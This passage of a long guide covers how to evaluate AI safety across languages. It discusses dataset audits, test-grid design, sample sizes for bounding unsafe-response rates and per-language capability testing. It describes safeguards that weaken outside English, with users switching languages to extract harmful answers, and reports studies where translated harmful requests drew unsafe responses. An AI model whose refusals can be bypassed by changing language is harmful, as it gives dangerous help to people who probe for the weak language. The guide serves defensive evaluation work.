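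Native Hausa data covers two of the six harm categories, hate speech and harassment. For self-harm, Onuoha and colleagues found no native, translated or synthetic Hausa data. The only Swahili self-harm prompts are transcreated. The researchers consider the self-harm gap and the similar one for sexual content the most urgent, because people often express these harms through idiom and euphemism, which translated English prompts are likely to miss.

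A safety benchmark that includes Hausa may test it with very few prompts. LSR, which its developer calls the first systematic benchmark of how refusals weaken across West African languages, has 14 prompts per language, and its reported results cover one model. That model refused about 90% of the English prompts and 40% of the Hausa ones. The difference is large enough to be worth following up, but each response changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

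Released files can also contain fewer prompts than the paper describes. Akinode and colleagues describe 986 prompts per language, but Onuoha and colleagues found only 300 in the released Hausa files. The missing 686 are the prompts that people in Nigeria wrote for African settings, plus versions of them that mix in English. Of the 300, 100 are harmless requests for measuring over-refusal, so only 200 test how a model handles harmful requests.

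According to the audit, this kind of shortfall occurs only for Hausa, its low-resource language. That is probably because the auditors listed the dataset only under Hausa, although it also covers Swahili. An author's activity page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists a change to remove both missing parts and shows a copy with about 2,400 rows, which would be 300 for each of the seven African languages and English.

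Agreement between annotators is a basic check on labels, which mean little if people label the same text differently. Only six of the 25 slices have a published figure for human agreement in the slice's language. Onuoha and colleagues do not count figures that cover a whole collection or compare a model grader with people. At least one figure was missing for a good reason, because having several people label the same abusive posts exposes more people to the abuse. Onuoha and colleagues recommend that dataset makers state such reasons openly.

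The data is also narrow in format. Every slice uses the Latin alphabet, so none covers Hausa written in Ajami, an Arabic-based script. UbuntuGuard is the only multi-turn dataset for content safety in Hausa and Swahili, even though models remain weakest at multi-turn conversations in such languages.

### Results that scarcity doesn't explain

Only the gaps in provenance and access clearly get steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa, which suggests that a shortage of text doesn't explain every kind of gap. Swahili has more slices than French, partly because four of its datasets share a pool of tweets, which different teams relabelled for sentiment, misinformation or hate speech. Such reuse depends on which collections researchers can build on, and it could happen in any language.

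Annotators agreed more in Hausa than in French, contrary to the expected order. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.75 and 0.66 in the two Hausa datasets that report it, compared with about 0.47 for the one French figure. The lowest score, 0.13, comes from the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, a carefully documented dataset for which local fact-checkers decided whether a passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which may not match distinctions that Kenyan readers make. An auditor who sees a low score should therefore check the labelling scheme before doubting the annotators.

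Which harms a language's data covers also depends on local events. Swahili has native misinformation data because researchers collected posts about an election, while French has none, although both languages have native data in four categories. Large datasets aren't always carefully labelled either. PolygloToxicityPrompts has 25,000 native French prompts, all scored by an automated tool rather than labelled by people.

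A case from India supports the same view. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites a hate-speech competition in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. Bodo had the fewest resources, but its best system outscored the best English one (0.85 against 0.81). Bodo annotators had also agreed more (0.63 against 0.37 for English), and the Bodo items were easier on average. The result shows how much a score depends on how the dataset was built, so it can't show that systems understand Bodo better.

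### How far to trust the audit

One annotator rated the gaps for each slice. The team reviewed doubtful cases together but did not measure how often two auditors would agree, an omission it criticises in others. The ratings involve judgement. For example, Swahili and French each lack native data in two harm categories, but the team rated Swahili's gap as moderate and French's as mild. It published its reasons for every rating, so readers can check any they dispute.

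The audit is also incomplete. Onuoha and colleagues found datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, and they expected to have missed some. The audit omits HausaSafety, a set of prompts based on West African threats, which Said and Sani (2025) used to test three leading models in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. It also omits the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark of July 2026, which has 4,216 validated tests according to Tech.Africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. The organiser's page, GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, lists Hausa's share as 21.6%, or about 900 tests if the percentage refers to the validated set.

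More data has appeared since the audit. AlphaNeural's *AfriGuard* covers ten African languages, including Hausa and Swahili, and three native speakers labelled each example, according to its dataset card. Anyone repeating the finding that Hausa has no self-harm data should check these newer datasets first.

### Two wider reviews

Three languages are a small sample, but broader surveys of the field show a similar pattern. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers and discarded the 28% that turned out not to concern safety. Among the rest, they counted 118 English-only papers in 2024 and 35 that covered any other language, compared with six and one in 2020. They describe this as a widening gap, which is true of the number of papers, but the share covering other languages rose unevenly from 14% to 23%.

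Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never name the language they studied, while all the other papers do. An auditor who finds a safety result that doesn't name a language should assume it applies to English until the data shows otherwise. Developers' reports have a similar gap. Of 20 leading models with wide language support and a published report, Yong and colleagues found only five whose developers described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. The review covers only papers that appeared at one family of language-technology conferences and had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it misses work published elsewhere or described in other terms.

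Its published results for early chatbots in ten languages also include real examples of an average hiding a weak language, as Model M's total did, so an auditor should ask for the lowest score too. ChatGPT had the best average for harmlessness, 85.6 out of 100, but scored 62.6 in Bengali. PaLM-2 averaged 82.2 and scored at least 70.1 in every language. Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

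Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 for safety and ten for ability, from 0 to 2 on each of nine aspects of design. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. This suggests that researchers can collect data in low-resource languages when they set out to, but Mustafa and Wu picked the ability benchmarks as methodological reference points, which may exaggerate the difference.

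The 27 safety benchmarks scored highest on reporting results for each language, with an average of 1.44, and lowest on dialect and code-switching, with 0.44. Eighteen scored zero on dialect and code-switching, so a good result on those 18 applies to standard written language and may not carry over to the way people usually type. Seven of the 27 didn't measure over-refusal.

When a second person rescored 12 of the benchmarks, agreement was moderate overall (0.43) but only 0.21 for dialect and code-switching. The definitions were then tightened and the scores revised, but small score differences between benchmarks still mean little. The review is not fully independent of the audit, because Mustafa mentored the people who wrote the audit.

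Of the 37 benchmarks in the review, 34 use text alone, which may be the review's most important finding for Model M. Among the exceptions, MuTox deals with toxic speech in 30 languages, and BharatBench tests ability in Indian languages through text, images and speech. Neither would show the hospital whether Model M refuses a dangerous request in spoken Hindi.

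## Choosing the conditions to test and the number of tests

Finding out how Model M handles dangerous requests in spoken Hindi requires new tests. No one can test every condition thoroughly, so the tester must choose which conditions to include and how many prompts to send in each.

### Building the grid

The tester first lists the dimensions that might affect the model's behaviour and the settings for each. Safety tests use types of harm instead of subject areas.

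| Dimension | Settings for Model M |
|---|---|
| Language | 12 declared languages |
| Input type | Text, image, speech |
| Type of harm | 10, such as self-harm and fraud |
| Length of conversation | Single-turn, multi-turn |
| Dialect or script | Standard, other (such as Hindi typed in Latin letters) |
| Code-switching | One language, mixed languages |
| Tool use | Off, on |
| Configuration | Bare model, deployed product |

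The first four dimensions give 12 × 3 × 10 × 2 = 720 conditions. The other four have two settings each, so including them multiplies the total by 16, to 11,520.

Configuration is the easiest dimension to add, because the tester can send the same prompts to the bare model and to the product. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing both, since it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the product's filters or both. The Forum also suggests varying cultural context and the user's fluency or expertise. Most grids are designed around fluent speakers, but many people write to chatbots in a second language.

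### Covering every pair of settings

Software testers have long had the same problem with programs that have many settings. One of their solutions is pairwise testing, in which every pair of settings occurs together in at least one test. For Model M, 120 of the 720 conditions are enough. Fewer would not be, because there are 12 × 10 = 120 pairs of language and harm, and each needs its own condition.

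A simple rule produces a suitable set. The tester numbers the languages 1 to 12 and the harms 1 to 10, then adds the two numbers for each pair. The tester divides the sum by 3 and uses text if the remainder is 0, an image if it is 1, and speech if it is 2. The test has a single turn if the sum is even and several if it is odd. For example, if Hindi is language 2 and self-harm is harm 4, the sum is 6, so the tester sends self-harm requests in Hindi as text in a single turn.

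Testing all pairs of settings works well for ordinary software because most failures depend on few settings. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo) describes a review of recalled medical devices. In the 109 recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs would have detected 97% of the flaws. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that in one NASA application, single settings triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two settings accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. But the guide warns that pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and is insufficient for mission-critical software.

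The missed failures are those that occur only when three or more settings combine. For example, Model M might handle self-harm requests safely in typed Hindi and in spoken English but not in spoken Hindi. The 120 conditions would miss this failure because they include spoken Hindi with three other harms but not with self-harm. They cover only a third of the 360 combinations of language, input type and harm. Covering every combination of three settings would take 360 conditions, half the grid.

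The method is also weaker for language models than for ordinary programs. A faulty line of code usually fails whenever the settings that trigger it occur together, so one test per condition can reveal it. A model may give a harmful response to only one request in twenty, so each condition needs many prompts. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo caution that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a long conversation is such a sequence.

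In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much pairwise testing misses in models that answer questions about images. They degraded the images (with blur, for instance), altered the questions (with typing errors, for instance), and tested each question under 400 combinations of image and question changes. In two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed with each change alone failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed.

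Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations per question. Pairwise sets found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable Qwen questions. Starting with the most severe changes found 65% to 68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. These percentages may not apply to Model M, because the study measured wrong answers, not unsafe ones, and its largest model had 8 billion parameters. But a developer with full results for an earlier model should probably use them to decide what to test first. Without such results, a pairwise set is a reasonable starting point, and the tester can add combinations of three settings that matter in practice, such as self-harm in spoken Hindi.

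Safety testers have begun to use the method. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) built a generator of test prompts that combines 14 types of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, giving 420 combinations. Their design allows pairwise selection, and they note that language could be added as another dimension.

### Why the intended conditions are not enough

A developer might hope to avoid most of this work by testing only the conditions it intends the model for. Makers of automated vehicles do something similar. They cannot list every driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, so they define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to function. In June, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News' *New global rules clear the road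 for driverless vehicles* (2026)). The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed defining such domains for general AI models. Khlaaf argued that without them, a model has too many possible applications for its risks to be evaluated, and noted that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs, never a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. On this view, the hospital should assess Model M as a Hindi telephone service for patients rather than for every possible use.

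The comparison also suggests when to repeat tests. A vehicle's safety case is the documented argument that it is safe. A proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, would require the maker to amend this case if the vehicle moves to an area with different traffic laws from those it has been shown to obey. Adding a language to a model's declaration is a comparable change and should require new evidence in that language.

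Engineers can design a driving feature to activate only on approved roads, but a language model usually answers whatever it receives, even outside its intended domain. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested in several languages whether models assigned to a particular job would decline requests outside it, and found every model unreliable. Adding instructions improved the results substantially, so a product that includes them can be confined better than a model without them.

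The other difference is that a person who wants harmful help can try one language after another, whereas bad weather occurs regardless of a vehicle's weaknesses. So a condition that almost nobody uses may matter more than its share of usage suggests.

### Setting priorities

For ordinary use, the number of people affected is a sensible starting point. Usage records show which languages people write in, including undeclared ones, but they undercount languages in which the model works badly, because people try it once and leave. Speaker numbers help correct for this by indicating how many people might use a better version.

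Suppose Model M receives 40,000 harmful requests a month in English and 2,000 in Swahili. An unsafe-response rate of 1% in English produces 400 harmful responses. The Swahili rate would have to reach 20% to produce as many. If the harms are equally serious and users don't change language to get an answer, the developer can justify spending more on English.

The severity of a harm can outweigh these numbers. The tester should set a stricter limit for the gravest harms, such as help with biological weapons, and testing against a stricter limit requires more prompts. A language also deserves more testing if misuse is more likely in it, either because groups that might carry out an attack use it or because the model's safeguards are likely to be weak in it.

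The Frontier Model Forum combines these considerations in three tiers, proposed in July 2026 for tests of weapons and advanced cyber risks:

1. Full evaluation for high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
2. Basic evaluation for additional languages.
3. A minimum safety standard for low-resource languages, together with targeted research.

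The Forum advises including more languages in adversarial tests, because attackers can exploit any language, even one with little ordinary use. Testers might therefore not need to check how well the model writes business letters in an undeclared language, but still need to check whether it refuses dangerous requests in that language. For weapons and cyberattacks, testers also need to measure how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do.

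The Forum doesn't say how many prompts each tier needs. That depends on what the tester wants to be able to conclude.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends *n* harmful requests and gets no harmful responses. If the true unsafe-response rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

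upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For larger samples, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Prompts sent, with no harmful response | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
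| 3,000 | 0.1% |

LSR has 14 prompts per language, so a model could refuse every request in Hausa and still have a true harmful-response rate there as high as 19%. Showing that a model is within Model M's 2% limit takes at least 149 prompts if every response is harmless, and at least 236 if one is harmful.

A tester who expects a few harmful responses needs a larger sample. A model with a true harmful-response rate of 1% is within the 2% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of producing no harmful responses to 149 prompts. The tester needs roughly 1,000 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that this model's rate is below 2%.

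The example below applies the tiers to Model M. In the first tier, the tester sends 60 prompts in each of a language's ten pairwise conditions, and in the second, 30. In the third, the tester sends 15 text prompts for each harm.

| Tier | Languages | Prompts per language | Upper bound if none is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Hindi and two others | 600 | 0.5% |
| 2 | The other eight declared languages | 300 | 1.0% |
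| 3 | Undeclared languages that work, such as Swahili | 150 | 2.0% |

The bounds apply to each language as a whole, over the mixture of conditions tested. Only 180 of Hindi's 600 prompts are spoken, and a clean result on those gives a bound of 1.7%. Each condition has 60 prompts, which gives a bound of 4.9%. A hospital that cares about one condition needs a separate sample of at least 149 prompts for it.

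The prompts also need to be reasonably independent. Testers often write a few templates and produce variations of each. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten variations and a correlation of just 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and advises using a statistical model of the clustering to calculate the reported bound.

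A clean result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used English benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But testers can't assume that a bound from translated benchmark prompts holds for the way callers to a Hindi telephone line speak.

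For very rare harms, sending more prompts becomes impractical. If a model gives dangerous weapons help once in 100,000 requests, testers need about 300,000 prompts to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Kaur argues that skilled testers who adapt to the model's answers can provide much stronger evidence if they have shown that their method succeeds on a model known to have the dangerous ability and rarely succeeds on an acceptable one. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

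### Comparing languages

Showing that Hindi is less safe than English usually takes more prompts than putting a bound on the rate in Hindi. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts needed in each language is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

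The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 5% rate takes about 585 prompts per language, or about 7,000 for all 12. Smaller differences take many more. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models requires 4,670 prompts per model. The well-known benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench have 520 and 400 prompts.

Comparing many languages also produces false alarms. If Model M were equally safe in all 12 languages, each comparison with English would have a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference. If the 11 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. It is somewhat lower because all 11 use the same English results. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 11, so that a difference counts only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than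 0.45% of the time. This raises the number of prompts needed per language from 585 to about 1,000. Alternatively, the tester can choose the two or three most important comparisons before seeing any results and correct only for those.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows what a modest sample can and can't establish. Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, machine-translated them into five languages and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. A guard model graded the responses. The test took about two hours on a laptop. Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright requests because they measured ability. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

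| Language | Unsafe, of 50 standard requests | Unsafe, of 25 requests with added context | Total of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Across the five languages, 35 of 375 responses were unsafe (9.3%), compared with none of 75 in English. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur by chance in about one of 770 tests. This somewhat overstates the certainty, because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five translations. When each language is compared with English separately, with a correction for five comparisons, all but Tagalog differ clearly. The sample is too small to rank the five languages, and the English rate could still be as high as 3.9%.

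Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and warns that it can't separate weak safeguards from translation errors or grading mistakes. The guard model marked six Yoruba responses to requests with added context as unsafe, but no Yoruba speaker checked them. Gaikwad suggests that the measured rates are a lower bound, because fully localised prompts might expose more failures. That is plausible, but unchecked grading could also have inflated the rates. The study is good evidence that a cheap first test can identify languages worth investigating, but only weak evidence of how unsafe the model is in any one of them.

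Fewer tests can be enough for some purposes. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues cut costs by at least 80% on some benchmarks by choosing the most informative prompts, but they aimed to rank models rather than bound a rate. Statistical models can also predict results for untested conditions, but those conditions remain outside the tested envelope.

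### Why repeated runs don't replace new prompts

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. A tester might therefore run each of 75 Hindi prompts four times and report 300 tests. The extra runs give more information about those 75 requests but none about requests the tester never wrote.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If *B* is the variation between prompts, *W* the average variation between runs of the same prompt, *N* the number of prompts and *R* the number of runs of each, then the variance of the overall score is

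(B + W/R) / N.

Running each prompt more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding prompts also reduces the error from variation between prompts. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 coding problems, with five runs per problem for each of two instructions. About 80% of the problems were solved either in all five runs or in none. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error by only 14%, whereas doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%. Treating every run as an independent test made the margins about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

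If Hindi safety prompts behaved like these problems, Model M's 300 responses would be worth about 93 independent prompts. A clean result would then give a bound of about 3% instead of 1%, which is too high to show that the model is within its 2% limit. Refusals may vary more from run to run than coding results do, which would make repetition more useful. The formula also applies to safety tests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which used 200 prompts with eight responses each, makes the same point about variation across prompts.

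Repeated runs help to classify individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority result of 20 runs for about 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised agreement to 95%. Repeated runs can also reveal prompts on which a model fails only occasionally, which matters because users can ask again. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful response each time, someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for a prompt improve little after about 20 to 50 runs.

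Reports should therefore give the number of prompts, the number of runs per prompt, and whether the failure rate counts prompts or runs. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model that gave a flagged response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

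Running some prompts more than once may still be worth the money, because a native speaker has to write and check each new prompt, while another run needs only computing time and grading. On Zhou and colleagues' figures, five runs per prompt make sense when a new prompt costs about 88 times as much as another graded response. If a new prompt costs less than about 3.5 times as much, the money is better spent on new prompts alone.

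## Measuring what the model can do in each condition

A model may have a low unsafe-response rate because it refuses harmful requests or because it lacks the ability to fulfill them. To tell which, the tester needs to measure the model's ability in the same condition as each safety result. These measurements also show which conditions belong in the working envelope. Most published measurements come from multiple-choice knowledge tests, which are easy to grade in any language.

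### Translated and local knowledge tests

MMLU, the best-known of these tests, consists of English questions on school and professional subjects. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended it to 42 languages. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a harder English test, and its current version covers 29 languages. Within each test, the questions are the same in every language, so a lower score in Swahili than in English points to the language or the translation rather than to harder subject matter.

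MMLU offers four answers per question, so guessing alone scores 25%. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the English test behind MMLU-ProX, offers ten, which cuts this to 10%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, its score *s* gives

k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

A score of 40% therefore means that the model answered 20% of the questions without guessing on a four-option test but 33% on a ten-option test. *30-point English-Swahili performance gap with clear language family hierarchy* (2026) quotes the first MMLU-ProX results, in which the best model scored 70.3% in English and 40.1% in Swahili. After the correction these scores become 67% and 33%, so the model answered about half as many questions without guessing in Swahili as in English.

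Translation keeps the subject matter of the original, which for both tests is centred on the United States. To test local knowledge, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, collected exam questions from local sources in 44 languages. A larger successor by Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, has over 220,000 questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African. It sorts them into four kinds:

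- region-agnostic: the answer is the same everywhere, as in physics
- region-conditional: the answer depends on the country, as with speed limits
- region-anchored: the answer is a widely documented fact about a place
- region-embedded: the answer appears mainly in local sources, as with folk practices

Each question also has an English translation, so a tester can ask it in either language. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model scored in the original language than in English.

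| Model | Region-agnostic questions | Region-embedded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.2 | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −10.1 | −0.3 |

Testing the first three models only in English would underestimate their local knowledge by 6 to 12 points. Part of that gap is probably translation error, because GPT-5.5 translated the questions without a full human check, and these models also did worse in English on questions unrelated to any region. Subtracting the first column from the second leaves about 5 or 6 points. Local terms are harder to translate than physics, so even this estimate may be a little high.

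The tested models seem to lack some facts altogether. As a group, they did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, came first in 55 of the 91 languages, but another model was clearly better in eight of the others.

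### How far the gap with English has closed

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 gives only average scores, 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. The newest scores for individual languages are in Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for programmers that now includes Fable 5.2. The table shows how far each model's score falls below its own English score, as a percentage of that score. The figures for Sonnet 3.5 (2024) come from an early version of Anthropic's page, and those for Sonnet 4.5 (2025) come from a later one.

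| Language | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Korean | 7.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 7.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Hindi | 10.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Bengali | 14.1 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Swahili | 16.1 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Yoruba | 35.1 | 20.3 | 6.4 | 1.5 |

The gap has narrowed in every listed language since 2024, and most in the languages that were furthest behind. The exact amounts are less certain because Sonnet 3.5 answered without the extended reasoning that the later models used, and the two newest columns use a different translation of MMLU. Anthropic also excludes up to 1.7% of the questions from each score because its safety filters blocked them or the model didn't answer. Fable 5.2's deficit in Yoruba is smaller than that, so the model's remaining differences between languages are too small to interpret.

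Smaller models are still further behind. Haiku 5.5, the smallest current model on the page, falls 13.0% short in Yoruba, though Haiku 3.5 fell 53.9% short in 2024. An auditor therefore needs to know which model a product uses. The page covers only 14 languages besides English, and Hausa and Lao are not among them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) provides a baseline for Hausa. On a translated science test, GPT-4o scored 75.4% in Hausa, compared with 94.8% in English, 86.5% in Swahili and 65.8% in Yoruba. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% in Amharic, far below what guessing would usually produce. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, so the tester should read the responses before drawing conclusions about what the model knows.

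Contamination can distort all these scores. The English MMLU questions have been public for years, and a model trained on them may match a translated question to the original and reproduce the memorised answer. Its score then shows that it can process enough Yoruba to match the question, but gives little evidence of whether it could work out the answer. Contamination can also exaggerate the gap between languages if the model matches the English wording more easily than the translation. About 78% of INCLUDE-2.0 was previously unpublished, but the benchmark is now on the web, so this protection won't last. A tester can check for contamination by writing about 50 new questions of similar difficulty and seeing whether the model scores lower on them.

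### Writing and carrying out tasks

The choice of test matters because a model can answer a multiple-choice question in Yoruba without writing any Yoruba. Averaged over all of INCLUDE-2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.3 points higher in the original languages than in English. But in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which gave models multi-step tasks in ten other languages, its success rate was 9.1 points lower than in English when one success in three attempts was enough. The gap was 17.5 points when it had to succeed on all three attempts, so it could often reach a solution in other languages but did so less reliably. When one success in three was enough, the gap was 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.4 for a small Qwen model. Part of the gap may come from the translations, since two agents tested on two sets of translations both did worse on the weaker set.

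A high score on a multilingual mathematics test is good evidence that a model can do mathematics, but weak evidence that it can write fluently in the languages tested. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between six open models' scores on one such test and their scores on an English mathematics test. The models mostly reasoned in English even when they answered in another language.

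Translation tests require the model to write. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) scored translations from English by their overlap with a reference translation. In Swahili, Google's translation system scored 36.5, GPT-5.4 scored 33.5 and Claude scored 28.9. These scores can be used to rank systems within a language but not to compare languages, because exact matches are harder to get in a language with many word endings. GPT-5.4 scored 14.3 in Marathi, for example, but that doesn't mean its Marathi is less than half as good as its Swahili.

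To test instruction-following, the tester can set everyday tasks with requirements that are easy to check, such as "reply in Hindi, in three sentences, and include the clinic's opening hours". A native speaker then judges whether the reply is correct and natural.

The tester should record replies in the wrong language separately. An English reply to a Hindi question may be accurate but useless to the person who asked. Anthropic advises developers to state the reply language in the system prompt, so a deployed product may reply in the right language more often than the model does without that instruction. In a safety test, a dangerous answer in the wrong language still counts as harmful, since the user can translate it.

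### Speech and images

A model that works well in typed Korean may not work well in spoken Korean. In *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 75.8% in English. The table shows how far scores in other languages differed from the English score, in percentage points, for this model and for Muse Spark 1.2, a much weaker one.

| Language | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 |
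|---|---|---|
| Japanese | +1.7 | −14.7 |
| French | +0.5 | −12.2 |
| Thai | −3.3 | −20.2 |
| Chinese | −3.4 | −28.7 |
| Arabic | −4.6 | −19.7 |
| Korean | −9.4 | −25.5 |

With about 300 to 350 questions per language, a difference of less than about seven points could easily be due to chance. Korean is the only language in which Gemini 3.8 Flash scores clearly lower than in English, and harder Korean recordings might explain some of the gap.

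MuLA-Bench has no Hindi, but *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (Ogunremi, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 23 languages, with 200 spoken questions in each. The baseline used one program to transcribe the speech and a text model to answer. It beat three open-weight models that take speech directly but lost to most of the commercial models. The direct speech models did better in languages that their developers explicitly support, so a declaration of support is some evidence of ability. But the recordings used synthetic voices, and native listeners rated how much of the Hindi they understood at 3.5 out of 5. A good result on these recordings may not carry over to patients on a telephone line.

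*VākQA* (2026) can help explain why a model fails on a spoken question. It contains 2,001 spoken Telugu questions with transcripts and English translations. If a model answers the typed English version of a question but not the typed Telugu version, it has the knowledge but can't retrieve it in Telugu. If it answers the typed Telugu version but not the spoken one, the problem is probably in recognizing the speech. If it fails on all three, it probably lacks the fact.

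When a test includes images, the tester can add a control with no text. *Beyond English* (2026) tested robot-control models that take camera images and a written instruction. Almost all did worse when the instruction wasn't in English, and some did hardly better than with no instruction. Without that comparison, a moderate score in Hindi might look like evidence that the model understood Hindi, even if it had worked from the images alone. *EXAM2* (2026) combines input types differently. Its questions are about recordings and its answer choices are pictures, and it covers six languages, including Malay.

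### Finding the working envelope

Nobody can run all these tests in every language, so the tester starts with a cheap screen:

1. List the candidate languages: those declared, those in usage records, those in the training data if the developer has published it, and close relatives of languages the model handles well.
2. Ask 50 new four-option questions in each. A model that only guesses has about a 3% chance of getting 19 or more right.
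3. In each language that passes, set everyday writing tasks and have native speakers judge whether the replies are usable.
4. Compare the share of usable replies with a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 60%.

If a model could read none of the 100 languages in a screen, about three would still pass by chance, but the model will then fail the writing tasks in those languages. The right threshold depends on the use, and a hospital would want far more than 60% for medical advice.

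The tester should keep the reading and writing results separate. If a model passes the reading test in a language but fails the writing test, that language is outside the working envelope for ordinary use. It still needs a safety test, because a model that can read a dangerous request in Cantonese can answer it in English.

### Separating "would not" from "could not"

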